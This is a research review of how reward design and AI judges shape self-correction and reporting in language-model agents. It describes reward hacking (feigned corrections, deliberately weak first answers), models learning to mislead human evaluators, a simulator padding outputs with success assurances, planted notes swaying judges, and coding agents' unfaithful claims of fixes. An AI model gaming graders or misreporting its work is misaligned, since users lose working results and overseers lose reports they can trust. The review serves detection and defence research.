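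Degraded first answers are easy to miss because training usually improves first answers overall. SCoRe's first attempts scored 60.0%, above the original model's 52.6% but below the 61.8% of the model trained for a single attempt. The gap between the two trained models is small, at nine problems, and may result from learning two tasks at once. The bonus is unlikely to be the cause, since first attempts also scored 60.0% without it.

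### Separating credit for the two attempts

In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) add a step in which the model judges its own first answer. The model writes a second answer only if it judges the first one wrong. Each right answer and each accurate judgment earns 1 point, and the second answer can also earn a correction bonus. Training adjusts each step using only that step's reward.

When Jiang and colleagues let later rewards influence earlier steps, the model began to call every answer wrong. They describe this as reward hacking. If the first answer is right, saying so earns 1 point and ends the exchange. Calling it wrong earns nothing for the verdict, but the model gets another attempt and can earn 1 point by repeating it. If the first answer is wrong, calling it wrong earns 1 point plus whatever the second attempt earns. So a model that reliably repeats its right answers never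 scores lower by calling its first answer wrong.

This behavior resembles feigned correction, since the model claims to have found a mistake and then returns the same answer. It also shows that passing credit between steps can corrupt the model's self-assessment as well as its first answer.

Jiang and colleagues tracked the share of second answers that differed from the first. This share fell quickly with ordinary two-attempt training, fell less with their version of SCoRe, and stayed high with PAG. PAG's high share is partly due to its design, because it writes a second answer only after rejecting the first.

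Accuracy gives a less dramatic picture. The table shows results on the same 500 maths problems for two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama3-8B.

| Training | First, Qwen | Final, Qwen | Gain, Qwen | First, Llama | Final, Llama | Gain, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 61.6% | 62.4% | +0.8 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 0.0 |
| Two attempts | 62.1% | 64.0% | +1.9 | 33.3% | 35.4% | +2.1 |
| SCoRe | 61.9% | 63.9% | +2.0 | 32.0% | 35.2% | +3.2 |
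| PAG | 62.2% | 65.2% | +3.0 | 35.1% | 36.7% | +1.6 |

Ordinary two-attempt training still produced gains of about 2 points, so a model that rarely changes its answers can make worthwhile changes when it does. The Llama results also show that the gain between attempts is a poor way to compare methods. SCoRe had the largest gain because its first attempts were the weakest, but its final answers were slightly worse than those from ordinary two-attempt training. PAG had the smallest gain of the two-attempt methods but the best final answers. A developer who chose a method by its gain would favour degraded first answers even if the training reward did not.

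The bonus had little effect on final accuracy in these experiments. On the Qwen model, PAG reached 64.7% without the bonus, 64.4% with the bonus alone, and 65.2% with the bonus and separate normalisation for answers and verdicts.

Another way to separate the attempts is to compare second attempts only with others that follow the same first attempt. *MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train a model that writes code to reproduce a chart from an image. A program runs the code and returns the resulting picture or an error message, and the model then revises its code.

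Before building their method, the researchers found that apparent corrections by existing models came mainly from fixing code that crashed. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of programs that ran rose by 10.7 percentage points on the second attempt, and the average score for matching the chart rose by 1.5. For charts whose code had already run, the score fell by about 1. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B showed the same pattern, with a fall of about 0.3.

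Their model first learns by imitating two-step examples in which the second chart scores at least 0.02 higher than the first on a 0-to-1 scale. This filter favours weak first attempts as well as good corrections, so a model that imitated both steps could also learn to make weak first attempts.

In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the program samples one first attempt and eight revisions of it, and GRPO trains only the revisions. All eight start from the same code, so a worse first attempt gives none of them an advantage over the others. SCoRe's bonus would have no effect in such a group. It would multiply the difference in reward between right and wrong revisions by 11 and, if the first answer was right, subtract the same amount from every revision's reward. GRPO's normalisation removes both changes.

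The protection ends in the second stage, where each of the eight samples has its own first attempt and the reward for the result applies to both attempts. Tang and colleagues got the best results when they rewarded only the quality of the final chart. This gives the model no direct reason to worsen its first chart, but it doesn't penalise a bad first chart either.

They also describe an optional bonus for any revision that scores higher than the original. With a bonus of 0.1, a chart that goes from 0.80 to 0.82 would earn 0.92, while one that stays at 0.85 would earn 0.85. The model could then earn more by leaving a small flaw to fix, even though the user would get a worse chart.

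### Keeping right answers and giving up wrong ones

A model that changes its answer after every objection looks responsive, but it will also replace right answers with wrong ones. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) of Microsoft Research train a model to tell good objections from bad ones. They used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B.

Each training exchange has three steps.

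1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate context, the same model argues against that answer, even if it looks correct. This step earns no reward.
3. The model reads the objection, says whether the challenger's answer is correct, and gives a final answer.

Abbasloo and Cheng tested the result by asking each model 327 questions and having 17 challengers dispute the answers. The challengers included the model itself and much stronger systems. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

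| Situation | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Gemma, before | Gemma, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, challenger wrong | 53.3% | 88.9% | 25.1% | 89.5% |
| Model wrong, challenger right | 84.1% | 53.3% | 93.2% | 55.4% |
| Both wrong | 3.5% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 3.8% |
| All questions | 63.5% | 75.8% | 52.1% | 67.4% |

Before training, both models accepted most valid corrections, but Qwen also gave up almost half of its right answers when the challenger was wrong, and Gemma gave up about three quarters. After training, both kept nearly nine in ten right answers but rejected almost half of the valid corrections. Overall accuracy rose partly because the models were right and the challengers wrong much more often than the reverse, about three times as often for the trained Qwen model.

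In a fairer test, the original and trained models get the same first answers and objections, and the two kinds of situation count equally. On that measure, training improved the Qwen model by 5.1 points and the Gemma model by 17.2. Abbasloo and Cheng also told the original models to keep their answers unless they had good reason to change, but the trained models still did better. Training therefore taught the models some judgement about when to revise an answer, but much of the change in Qwen was a general shift towards keeping its first answer.

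The "both wrong" row is the closest to self-correction, because nobody has supplied the right answer. Success in this row stayed rare after training. Gemma's success rate fell, but it also fell with the other training methods in the study, probably because the trained models now solved the easier of these questions on the first try.

Training a model to correct itself doesn't seem to teach it to resist bad objections. Abbasloo and Cheng trained both models with their own version of SCoRe, and the trained models kept only 49.1% and 28.9% of their right answers when the challenger was wrong, close to the rates for the untrained models.

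### A reward that makes a degraded first answer break even

Abbasloo and Cheng's reward gives 1 point for a right first answer and 0.4 for a correct verdict on the challenger's answer. A right final answer earns 1 point, or 2 if the model and the challenger were both wrong. The model loses 0.5 for giving up a right answer and 0.5 for rejecting a valid correction. The next table adds these up, assuming the verdict is wrong only in the two penalised cases.

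| First answer | Challenger's answer | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | Right | 2.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 1.4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −0.5 |

Here the first answer receives credit for the whole exchange, so the reward alone has to discourage degraded first answers, and it barely does. A wrong first answer that the model later corrects without help earns 2.4 points, the same as being right throughout. If the reward for such a correction were more than 2 points, starting with a wrong answer would earn more whenever the challenger was also wrong.

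During training, the challenger was right about 38% of the time when the model's first answer was wrong, and adopting the challenger's answer in those cases earns only 1.4 points. Even a model that started wrong and always ended with the right answer would average about 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 for being right throughout.

Abbasloo and Cheng briefly mention that they have observed degraded first answers in their own codebase, but they do not describe the reward that caused this or how much accuracy fell. They report that with their final method, first-answer accuracy did not fall during training, and fewer than 2% of the trained model's answers were in an unreadable format. Final answers repeated the challenger's about 40% of the time, compared with 69% when the final answer earned no reward, so the gains did not come from copying the challenger more often.

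The accuracy check is weak on its own, as Abbasloo and Cheng acknowledge, because every training method improved first answers. Their results also allow a stronger comparison with models trained only to answer once. On nine public benchmarks, the challenge-trained Qwen model got 55.6% of first answers right, and the one trained on single answers got 54.1%. For Gemma, the figures were 36.9% and 37.0%. This is good evidence that the final reward did not degrade first answers on any large scale.

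In the same comparison, their version of SCoRe may have trained Gemma to give worse first answers. Only 32.9% of its first answers were right, about 4 points below single-answer training, though results varied widely between runs. The cause could be harmless, since SCoRe's first stage keeps first answers close to the original model's and the second stage lasted only 50 steps. About 5% of first attempts were also unreadable during training. But the bonus was set at α = 10, and they describe the method as having "no discounting across turns". If this means that the second attempt's reward was also credited in full to the first, the reward favoured degraded first answers. On Qwen, SCoRe's first answers were slightly better than those from single-answer training, so the evidence is mixed.

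Comparing two training runs that differ only in whether the first attempt gets credit for the later correction would settle whether training teaches a model to give worse first answers. The result would also matter to people who never ask for a correction, because the first prompt in training is an ordinary question, and a model that learned to answer it badly would probably do the same in normal use.

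The two penalties in this reward are equal, and either error lowers the total reward by 1.9. Surrendering a right answer reduces it from 2.4 to 0.5, and rejecting a valid correction reduces it from 1.4 to −0.5. Yet the trained models reject valid corrections far more often than they surrender right answers. When Abbasloo and Cheng raised the penalty for rejecting corrections from 0.5 to 2, the Qwen model accepted valid corrections 6.5 percentage points more often and kept its right answers 5.3 points less often, so its average over the two situations barely changed. Like the penalty for abstaining, these penalties can change how readily a model gives way without improving its ability to tell when it should.

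### Does reflection change answers or confirm them?

Reasoning models often write that they will check their work before finishing, but experiments on second attempts suggest caution in taking this as evidence that they did. When Abbasloo and Cheng asked the original Qwen model to review and update its answer, it kept the same answer in 95% of cases. On the nine public benchmarks, the review raised average accuracy only from 50.0% to 50.1%.

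This probably overstates how often a first review would confirm an answer, because the model had already reconsidered once when it answered again after an objection. The prompt's wording also matters. Gemini dropped 30% of its right answers after the prompt that said there might be an error, while Qwen's results barely changed after a neutral request. In both cases, the prompt seems to have influenced the outcome more than any successful check did.

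A model that confirms most of its answers may be right to do so, so the useful measure is how often it confirms its wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues measured this on maths by asking models to judge their own solutions. The original Qwen2.5-7B recognised 14.3% of its wrong answers as wrong, compared with 15.2% after SCoRe training and 76.4% after PAG training, which rewards accurate verdicts. The PAG-trained model also accepted 94.2% of its right answers. A model can therefore learn to produce better second answers without learning to say when its first answer was wrong, but rewarding the verdict directly works well when a program can check it.

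A changed answer can also be superficial. Abbasloo and Cheng had three frontier models judge the reasoning behind changed answers without knowing which answers were right. In all 121 cases where an original model had given up a right answer, the judges found that it had conceded without a valid objection or merely restated the challenge. They found the same in 49% of the 89 cases where the model had moved from a wrong answer to a right one. These count as real fixes because the error is gone, but about half of them came from accepting the challenger's answer with little evaluation.

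All this evidence comes from visible text, and every model except Gemini had about 9 billion parameters or fewer. It doesn't show how often larger reasoning models change course during a long solution, before committing to an answer.

### How these rewards treat an honest admission

A model that has checked its work and still can't solve the problem should be able to say so, but SCoRe's reward gives it no incentive to. If its first answer was wrong, "I can't find the error" gets a reward of 0, the same as a cosmetic revision, whereas another guess might be right. If its first answer was right, admitting doubt counts as a wrong second answer and is penalized as much as a real mistake.

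Abbasloo and Cheng use a harsher reward. If the model does not give a readable verdict on the challenge, the whole exchange earns −0.75, even if the first answer was right. A reply such as "I can't tell which of us is right" would therefore earn less than any outcome in the table above, including rejecting a valid correction. The rule makes the model reach a decision, but it also teaches the model to give a definite verdict when it is undecided.

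PAG comes closest to rewarding honesty. A model that correctly calls its first answer wrong keeps the point for that verdict even if its second attempt fails, so admitting the error earns more than defending it. But with two attempts, there is no verdict on the second answer, so a failed correction looks the same as a successful one. A trainer could add a final verdict and reward it only for accuracy. The model would then earn more for reporting a failed correction than for claiming it had succeeded.

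## Tests of graders: what judges pay for

Training against a judge reinforces whatever the judge scores highly, and researchers can find out what that is without training a model. They take finished work whose outcome they know, have the judge score it, and compare the scores with the outcomes. If false claims of success score higher than admissions of failure, training on those scores would reinforce the false claims.

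Advani ran this test on two collections of agents' work, one from customer service and one from personal apps.

### How Advani labelled the failures

The customer-service data come from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which agents help simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. After each conversation, a program checks whether the database is in the state the task required. Advani collected 9,876 conversations by agents from eight model families, and the agents failed in 1,730 of them.

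Advani sorted the failures by checking the agent's closing message against two lists of text patterns. The first list catches claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "has been". The second catches admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". A message that matches only the first list counts as a false success, and one that matches only the second counts as an honest failure. A message that matches both or neither counts as ambiguous. Human labels for 200 of the clear cases agreed with the patterns 91.5% of the time.

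| Domain | Failed conversations | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 of 1,797 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 of 4,029 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 of 4,050 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of failures. False successes make up about 10% of all conversations for the airline and the shop. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

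The labels are rougher than the agreement figure suggests. The patterns detect a claim but don't check whether the action it describes took place. An agent that refunded the wrong amount and accurately said so would count as a false success. The second list also includes "shall I proceed?", which is not an admission.

In telecom, unlike the other two domains, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. Advani suggests that this independent check discourages false claims. It may, but the comparison relies on one domain with 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in additional ways.

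The second collection avoids the problem of wording. In AppWorld, agents write code to operate apps for email, shopping and payments. When they finish, they record "success" or "fail" in a database, and separate tests check the result. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of 1,879 runs that failed these tests.

The 75.8% figure depends heavily on which runs Advani kept. The full collection has 8,190 runs by four older models, including GPT-4o. Advani dropped two of the four agent designs because they never recorded a failure, and also dropped every run that ended without a status. The two remaining designs had 1,042 runs without a status. If all of those failed, false successes would make up about 49% of these designs' failures. So 75.8% is the share of false successes among failed runs that reported a result, and it doesn't describe agents in general.

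### Judges believe claims of success

Advani tested five judges on about 300 of the customer-service conversations. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level for that verdict, and Advani converted the two into a failure score.

The results use AUROC, which is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A judge that scores below 0.5 tends to give the true success the higher failure score.

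| Judge | Full conversation | Closing message removed | Full conversation and expected actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | – |

No setup exceeded 0.65. Judges did not beat the best score in the table when they were given a checklist, went through the conversation turn by turn, or saw nothing the agent said. Four of the five judges did better without the closing message, which suggests that it misled them. The last column is the most surprising, because those judges could have compared the agent's actions with a list of the actions a correct solution required.

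Advani then compared false successes with honest failures. Across all 25 combinations of judge and prompt, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, so in at least 70% of pairs the judge gave the honest failure the higher failure score. Both outcomes are failures, so a judge that recognised every failure with equal confidence would score 0.5. The judges presumably identified most of the honest failures correctly, since the agent had reported them, but they wrongly accepted the false claims of success.

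For training, the order of the scores matters more than the reason for it. These judges give true and false claims of success almost the same score, and honest reports of failure a much lower one. Three judges that Advani examined more closely gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, to conversations worded like honest failures than to conversations worded like completed tasks.

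GRPO would turn this gap into a strong push towards false claims. In a hypothetical group of eight attempts at a task the model can't do, the judge gives 0.7 to the four that claim success and 0.4 to the four that admit failure. The false claims then have an advantage of +1 and the admissions −1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a gap of 0.03 would produce the same advantages. A program that checked the database would give all eight attempts 0 and favour neither kind, so on tasks the model can't do, this kind of judge is worse than a reward that ignores honesty.

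A trainer could try to correct the gap with a bonus for admissions, but the bonus would also reward an agent that gave up on a refund it could have issued.

In the AppWorld test, the judges saw only the list of calls that the agent made to the apps, and the best AUROC was 0.54. A perfect judge could have scored 0.5, because the test compared false successes with honest failures but asked only whether the agent had finished the task, which it hadn't in either case. The result is therefore weak evidence for Advani's claim of a second failure to detect false success. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores are better evidence of a bias. It scored 0.37 when it saw the calls alone and 0.27 when it also saw the task and a reminder that an agent can't change anything by only reading data. Advani attributes this to judges taking a long series of actions as a sign that the work got done.

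### Word counts catch more, but make a poor reward

Advani also trained simple classifiers to tell false successes from true ones. One of them, a set of decision trees that uses counts of words and word pairs, reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. When it was trained on the airline and tested on the shop, or the reverse, its average fell to about 0.67 because it relies on the vocabulary of each business.

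A company could use such a classifier to choose which conversations a person should review. When each method flagged the 10% of conversations it scored as most suspicious, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. Flagging at random would catch 10%.

Half of the conversations that the classifier flagged were false alarms. The judge's precision was slightly higher, at 58%, but the published figures imply that false successes made up nearly half of its test conversations, compared with about 7% of the classifier's. On the classifier's mix, the judge would still catch only about 15% of false successes, and roughly nine in ten of its flags would be false alarms.

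The classifier's 50% false-alarm rate is tolerable when a person reads each flagged conversation. Used as a penalty in training, the classifier would punish an agent for doing a job properly about as often as for making a false claim. A model could also avoid the penalty by choosing other words, because the classifier's most informative features include "successfully" and "has been".

In a small test of how wording affects verdicts, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success, leaving the agent's actions and the outcome unchanged. The classifier's verdict flipped in 10 of the 50 cases, and two judges' verdicts each flipped in 11 of the 45 cases with explicit admissions of failure. Advani concludes that both methods are similarly vulnerable, with 20 to 25% of verdicts flipping.

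For the judges, a flip presumably means that the verdict changed from "failed" to "completed". If so, a false sentence at the end earned the reward about a quarter of the time. For the classifier, however, Advani counts a flip when it puts the probability of false success above 50%, which is the right answer because the rewritten conversations are false successes. On this reading, the classifier missed the other 40, so it is far easier to fool than the 20% suggests.

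### Optimising against a grader that makes mistakes

These results show what a judge would reward, not that any given model was trained on such a judge. The tau2-bench conversations don't show how developers trained the agents, which may have learned to close confidently from ordinary customer-service text. Experiments in which a model improves its work against a fallible grader come closer to testing whether graders cause such behavior, and the first of them predate Advani's study by two years.

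In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays. One copy of the model judged each essay, giving feedback and scores out of ten, and another copy rewrote it. They repeated this five times. The judge's scores climbed well above those of human readers who used the same scoring guide. Human scores for grammar and punctuation kept rising, but those for depth, detail and style stopped improving after the first revision or fell in the last few. The judge was therefore giving higher scores for later revisions that were close to cosmetic.

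Pan and colleagues did not train the model, so feedback in the prompt was enough to open a gap between the judge's scores and human scores. This effect depended on what the judge could see. A fresh copy of the model that read each essay without the earlier drafts and comments gave scores close to the human ones. The gap also lost statistical significance when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and human scores also rose in the later rounds.

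Trainers who reward second attempts can therefore take an easy precaution by having a judge score each attempt without seeing the history. This would not be enough to stop false successes, because Advani's judges had taken no part in the conversations they read and still believed the claims.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used flawed rewards to train models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems. For the questions, the rewards came from reward models trained on human judgments. For the programming problems, a program received a reward if it passed the two simplest tests, which imitates how people check code when they are short of time.

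They then paid people to judge the answers, giving them three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The table shows how often the evaluators accepted the model's answers to problems it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Judgments of answers to such questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
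| Questions | General chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, although the answers were hardly more often correct. On the questions, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests they wrote themselves, which the programs often passed. In one published example, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test its evaluator tried.

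Lack of effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the result, because they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Training alone doesn't explain it either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Since the behaviour changed with the reward, there is a strong case for calling it reward hacking. However, the models are small and now old, and evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors.

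In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team trained models to simulate the systems that agents work in. The simulator reads an agent's command and predicts what a terminal, search engine or phone would show next. During training, a language model judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality.

The simulator learned to add assurances to its output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. This fills a gap in Advani's evidence by showing a model that learned during training to claim success because a judge rewarded such claims.

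The Qwen team responded in three ways:

- A program checks some of the predictions and contributes a tenth of the weight in the reward.
- Where only one output can be right, the judge must look for an exact match, so added praise earns nothing.
- The training software extracts the prediction before scoring, so the judge never sees the simulator's reasoning and any praise it contains.

The second measure addresses the problem most directly, because the third can't remove an assurance from inside the prediction. *Qwen-AgentWorld* doesn't report how common the assurances were, how much they raised the scores or how far each measure reduced them, so it is only an example of the behaviour. An agent that trains in such a simulator could also read that its action had worked when the real system would have returned an error, and would then learn to report success in good faith.

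### Judges that inspect files and databases

A natural remedy is to let the judge inspect the result. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the files, databases and office documents that agents left behind and gave judges tools to inspect them. The benchmark also includes web searches, where the judge can look up the facts. The next table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a judge's approvals that are correct with the share of real successes it approves. A perfect judge scores 100.

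| Tasks | GPT-5-mini, no tools | GPT-5-mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentations | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| All tasks | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools raised both judges' scores by about 13 points overall. The gain was smallest on database tasks, the closest match to Advani's customer-service tasks. Successes and failures are roughly balanced on those tasks, so a judge that approved everything would score about 67. GPT-5-mini did no better than that even though it could query the database.

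More queries helped, at least up to a point, but more reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5-mini scored 76.0 overall with medium reasoning effort and 73.8 with high. Shi and colleagues do not separate false successes from honest failures, so their results don't show whether inspection removes the preference for confident claims.

A judge can also inspect the evidence and then disregard it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges tools to run code, query databases and read files. They first recorded each judge's verdict on an agent's work. Then they ran the judge again, telling it in one added sentence that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. This false claim overturned up to 40% of the initially correct verdicts.

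In two thirds to three quarters of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then gave the verdict in the note anyway. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location but still gave the agent a failing verdict. The two open models more often stopped investigating too early or made up evidence.

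The note came from a supposed expert, not from the agent under review, so this is only indirect evidence about agents' false claims of success. Some variations of the test come closer to that case. A note placed in the middle of the agent's own record had about half the effect of one in the judge's instructions. Confident wording had more effect than tentative wording. In four of the five datasets, notes that wrongly reported a failure overturned more verdicts than notes that wrongly reported a success. The reverse was true in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Brown and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the agents' records in that dataset contain passing tests, which make a claim of success harder to reject. A coding agent that falsely reports a fix also often has some passing tests to show.

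They also tried four simple defences on one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table includes "helpful" reversals, in which the note happened to correct a wrong verdict.

| Defence | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| An instruction not to trust any stated outcome | 5% | 12% |
| A checking guide drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
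| A requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| A second review of "failed" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The single instruction worked best and adds almost no work, so a trainer who uses a judge has little reason to leave it out. Requiring the judges to cite evidence helped much less, probably because they had usually found the evidence already. Brown and colleagues knew what the false note would look like when they wrote the most effective defences, and they expect weaker results against claims a designer has not anticipated.

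None of these tests trained a model against a judge with tools. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team, describes something similar. One of the team's judges for web pages operates the finished page in a browser. The team reports that this judge is harder to exploit with length than judges that only read the code. For software bugs, the team kept ordinary tests as the reward but filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored the agent's record for cheating, such as looking up the published fix. On three benchmarks, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

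This is encouraging evidence that a reward can account for how an agent worked as well as what it produced. However, the cheating consisted of actions that leave a trace, and a model can write a false closing message without taking any suspicious action. *The Verification Horizon* also argues that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, because a stronger model finds weaknesses that a weaker one could not. Wen and colleagues' experiment fits that pattern, since the evaluators' usual checks became less reliable once a model had trained against an imitation of those evaluators.

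Where a program can check the final state, a trainer can avoid much of the problem by using the program to check whether the task is done and the judge only to report what the agent claimed. Reading a claim is much easier than verifying it. GPT-5 agreed with Advani's human labels 83.5% of the time, and the simple text patterns did better. Comparing the claim with the final state separates false claims of success from honest reports of failure, which is necessary for rewarding honest reports, but it can't show whether an agent that admitted failure could have done the task.

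## Records of real work: how often agents claim fixes they did not make

A developer who was getting errors about missing database tables asked a coding agent to repair the code that sets up the tables. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. After the developer objected, the agent reread the routine and found that the routine discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

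*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) takes this case from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions whose developers agreed to publish their logs. The agent did change the code, but the change did not fix the error. Advani could catch false claims with a program that had access to the correct final state of a database. Ordinary software work rarely comes with such a program, so Yang and colleagues compared agents' reports with logs of the agents' actions.

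### Claims that agents withdrew

Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 episodes that *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had classed as inaccurate reporting. They kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded that the claim was wrong or unsupported. Because the models that Abbasloo and Cheng tested often gave up correct answers after bad objections, a concession is weak evidence that a claim was wrong, so Yang and colleagues checked each claim against the log. They set aside 56 of the 395 claims because the log didn't contain enough evidence to judge them, and sorted the other 339 into four groups.

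| Group | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page, but the page still asked for 100 results |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed silent audio on one component without a test that isolated it |
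| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent called a new version "deployed and healthy" after a health check of the old one |

Some claims belong to more than one group.

Most of the first group are false successes. In 110 claims, the largest part, the agent overstated how much of the work was complete. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project. In another 71 claims, the agent promised behaviour that failed under a condition the task included. In a further 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. For example, an agent tested a plug-in against a stand-in for the real program and told the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next try.

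The tests in these cases did pass, so a reward based on them would have given the work full marks despite the false claim about it.

The percentages cover only disputes that a user started and an agent conceded. Users are more likely to notice a crashed server than a wrong count, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all agents' false claims than of these disputes.

### What a false report costs the user

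Yang and colleagues followed 286 disputes from the first disputed report to the last exchange about the problem.

| Work on the problem | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further user turns | 4.3 | 3 | 9 |
| Agent's tool calls | 35.2 | 19 | 85.8 |
| Recorded agent time, in minutes | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

The recorded time covers the agent's replies and commands. It excludes the time users spent reading and testing between messages, so they probably lost more time than was recorded.

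But an honest report would not have saved all of this effort. The agent that uploaded its work to the wrong place would still have had to find the right one and upload it again, even if it had admitted the problem at once. Yang and colleagues don't compare these cases with honest failures, which would show how much time the false claims themselves wasted.

Users were also less happy during these disputes. A language model labelled 40.3% of their messages as dissatisfied, compared with 17.9% of messages from other sessions. Some of that annoyance must have been about software that still didn't work, regardless of what the agent had said.

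### How many reports contain an unsupported claim

To get an estimate that doesn't depend on complaints, Yang and colleagues drew 500 other sessions at random and took one report from each session that contained any. After they removed reports that were out of scope or unclassifiable, 435 remained. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the log up to that point, and another checked the results. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those.

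A claim counted as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or did not fully support it, so some claims counted as unfaithful may have been true. Small errors counted too, and a long report has more chances to contain one. Yang and colleagues' published detection results imply that about a fifth of the individual claims were unfaithful.

The 37% is therefore not the share of fixes that failed. Multiplying it by 69.3% wouldn't give the rate of false successes either, because the 69.3% comes from disputes, and Yang and colleagues don't break down the random sample by type.

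The estimate also covers a narrow set of agents and developers. Tang and colleagues analysed SWE-chat sessions from January to April 2026, in which Claude models wrote 94.9% of the responses with a recorded model. The developers were early adopters working on public projects. If they abandoned the work from a session, it may have left no log, so some of the worst failures could be missing. Even so, this is better evidence of frequency than a count of complaints, because nobody had to notice an error for it to be counted.

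### Checking reports against the log

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check reports. The model reads the full report and the log of the work before it, but nothing the user said afterwards. It picks out the claims it can check and compares each with the log. Guided by the four groups of errors, it checks whether a reported result matches the recorded one, whether the evidence concerns the right version of the software, whether it covers the whole task, and whether anything established the stated cause. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and quotes its evidence.

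For the baseline, the same model received the same material and a one-line request to find any unfaithful claims. The table compares the two on 2,356 claims from the random sample. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two labels, and the counts in the last two rows follow from the published precision and recall.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims flagged | 421 of 484 | 289 of 484 |
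| Faithful claims flagged by mistake | 42 of 1,872 | 78 of 1,872 |

These results are much better than those of Advani's judges, which could barely tell false successes from true ones. FaithDetector uses a newer model and checks one claim at a time instead of giving a verdict on a whole conversation. The strong baseline suggests that the newer model accounts for much of the difference, though the two studies also used different data. The score may also overstate the detector's accuracy, because the researchers who labelled the claims relied on the same logs as the detector, and both would miss a false claim that left no trace in those logs.

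About 9% of FaithDetector's alarms were wrong, compared with half of those from Advani's word-count classifier. FaithDetector is therefore a more plausible training signal, but it still missed 13% of the unfaithful claims. Training against it would favour the kinds it misses, and Yang and colleagues warn that agents could learn to evade such a detector.

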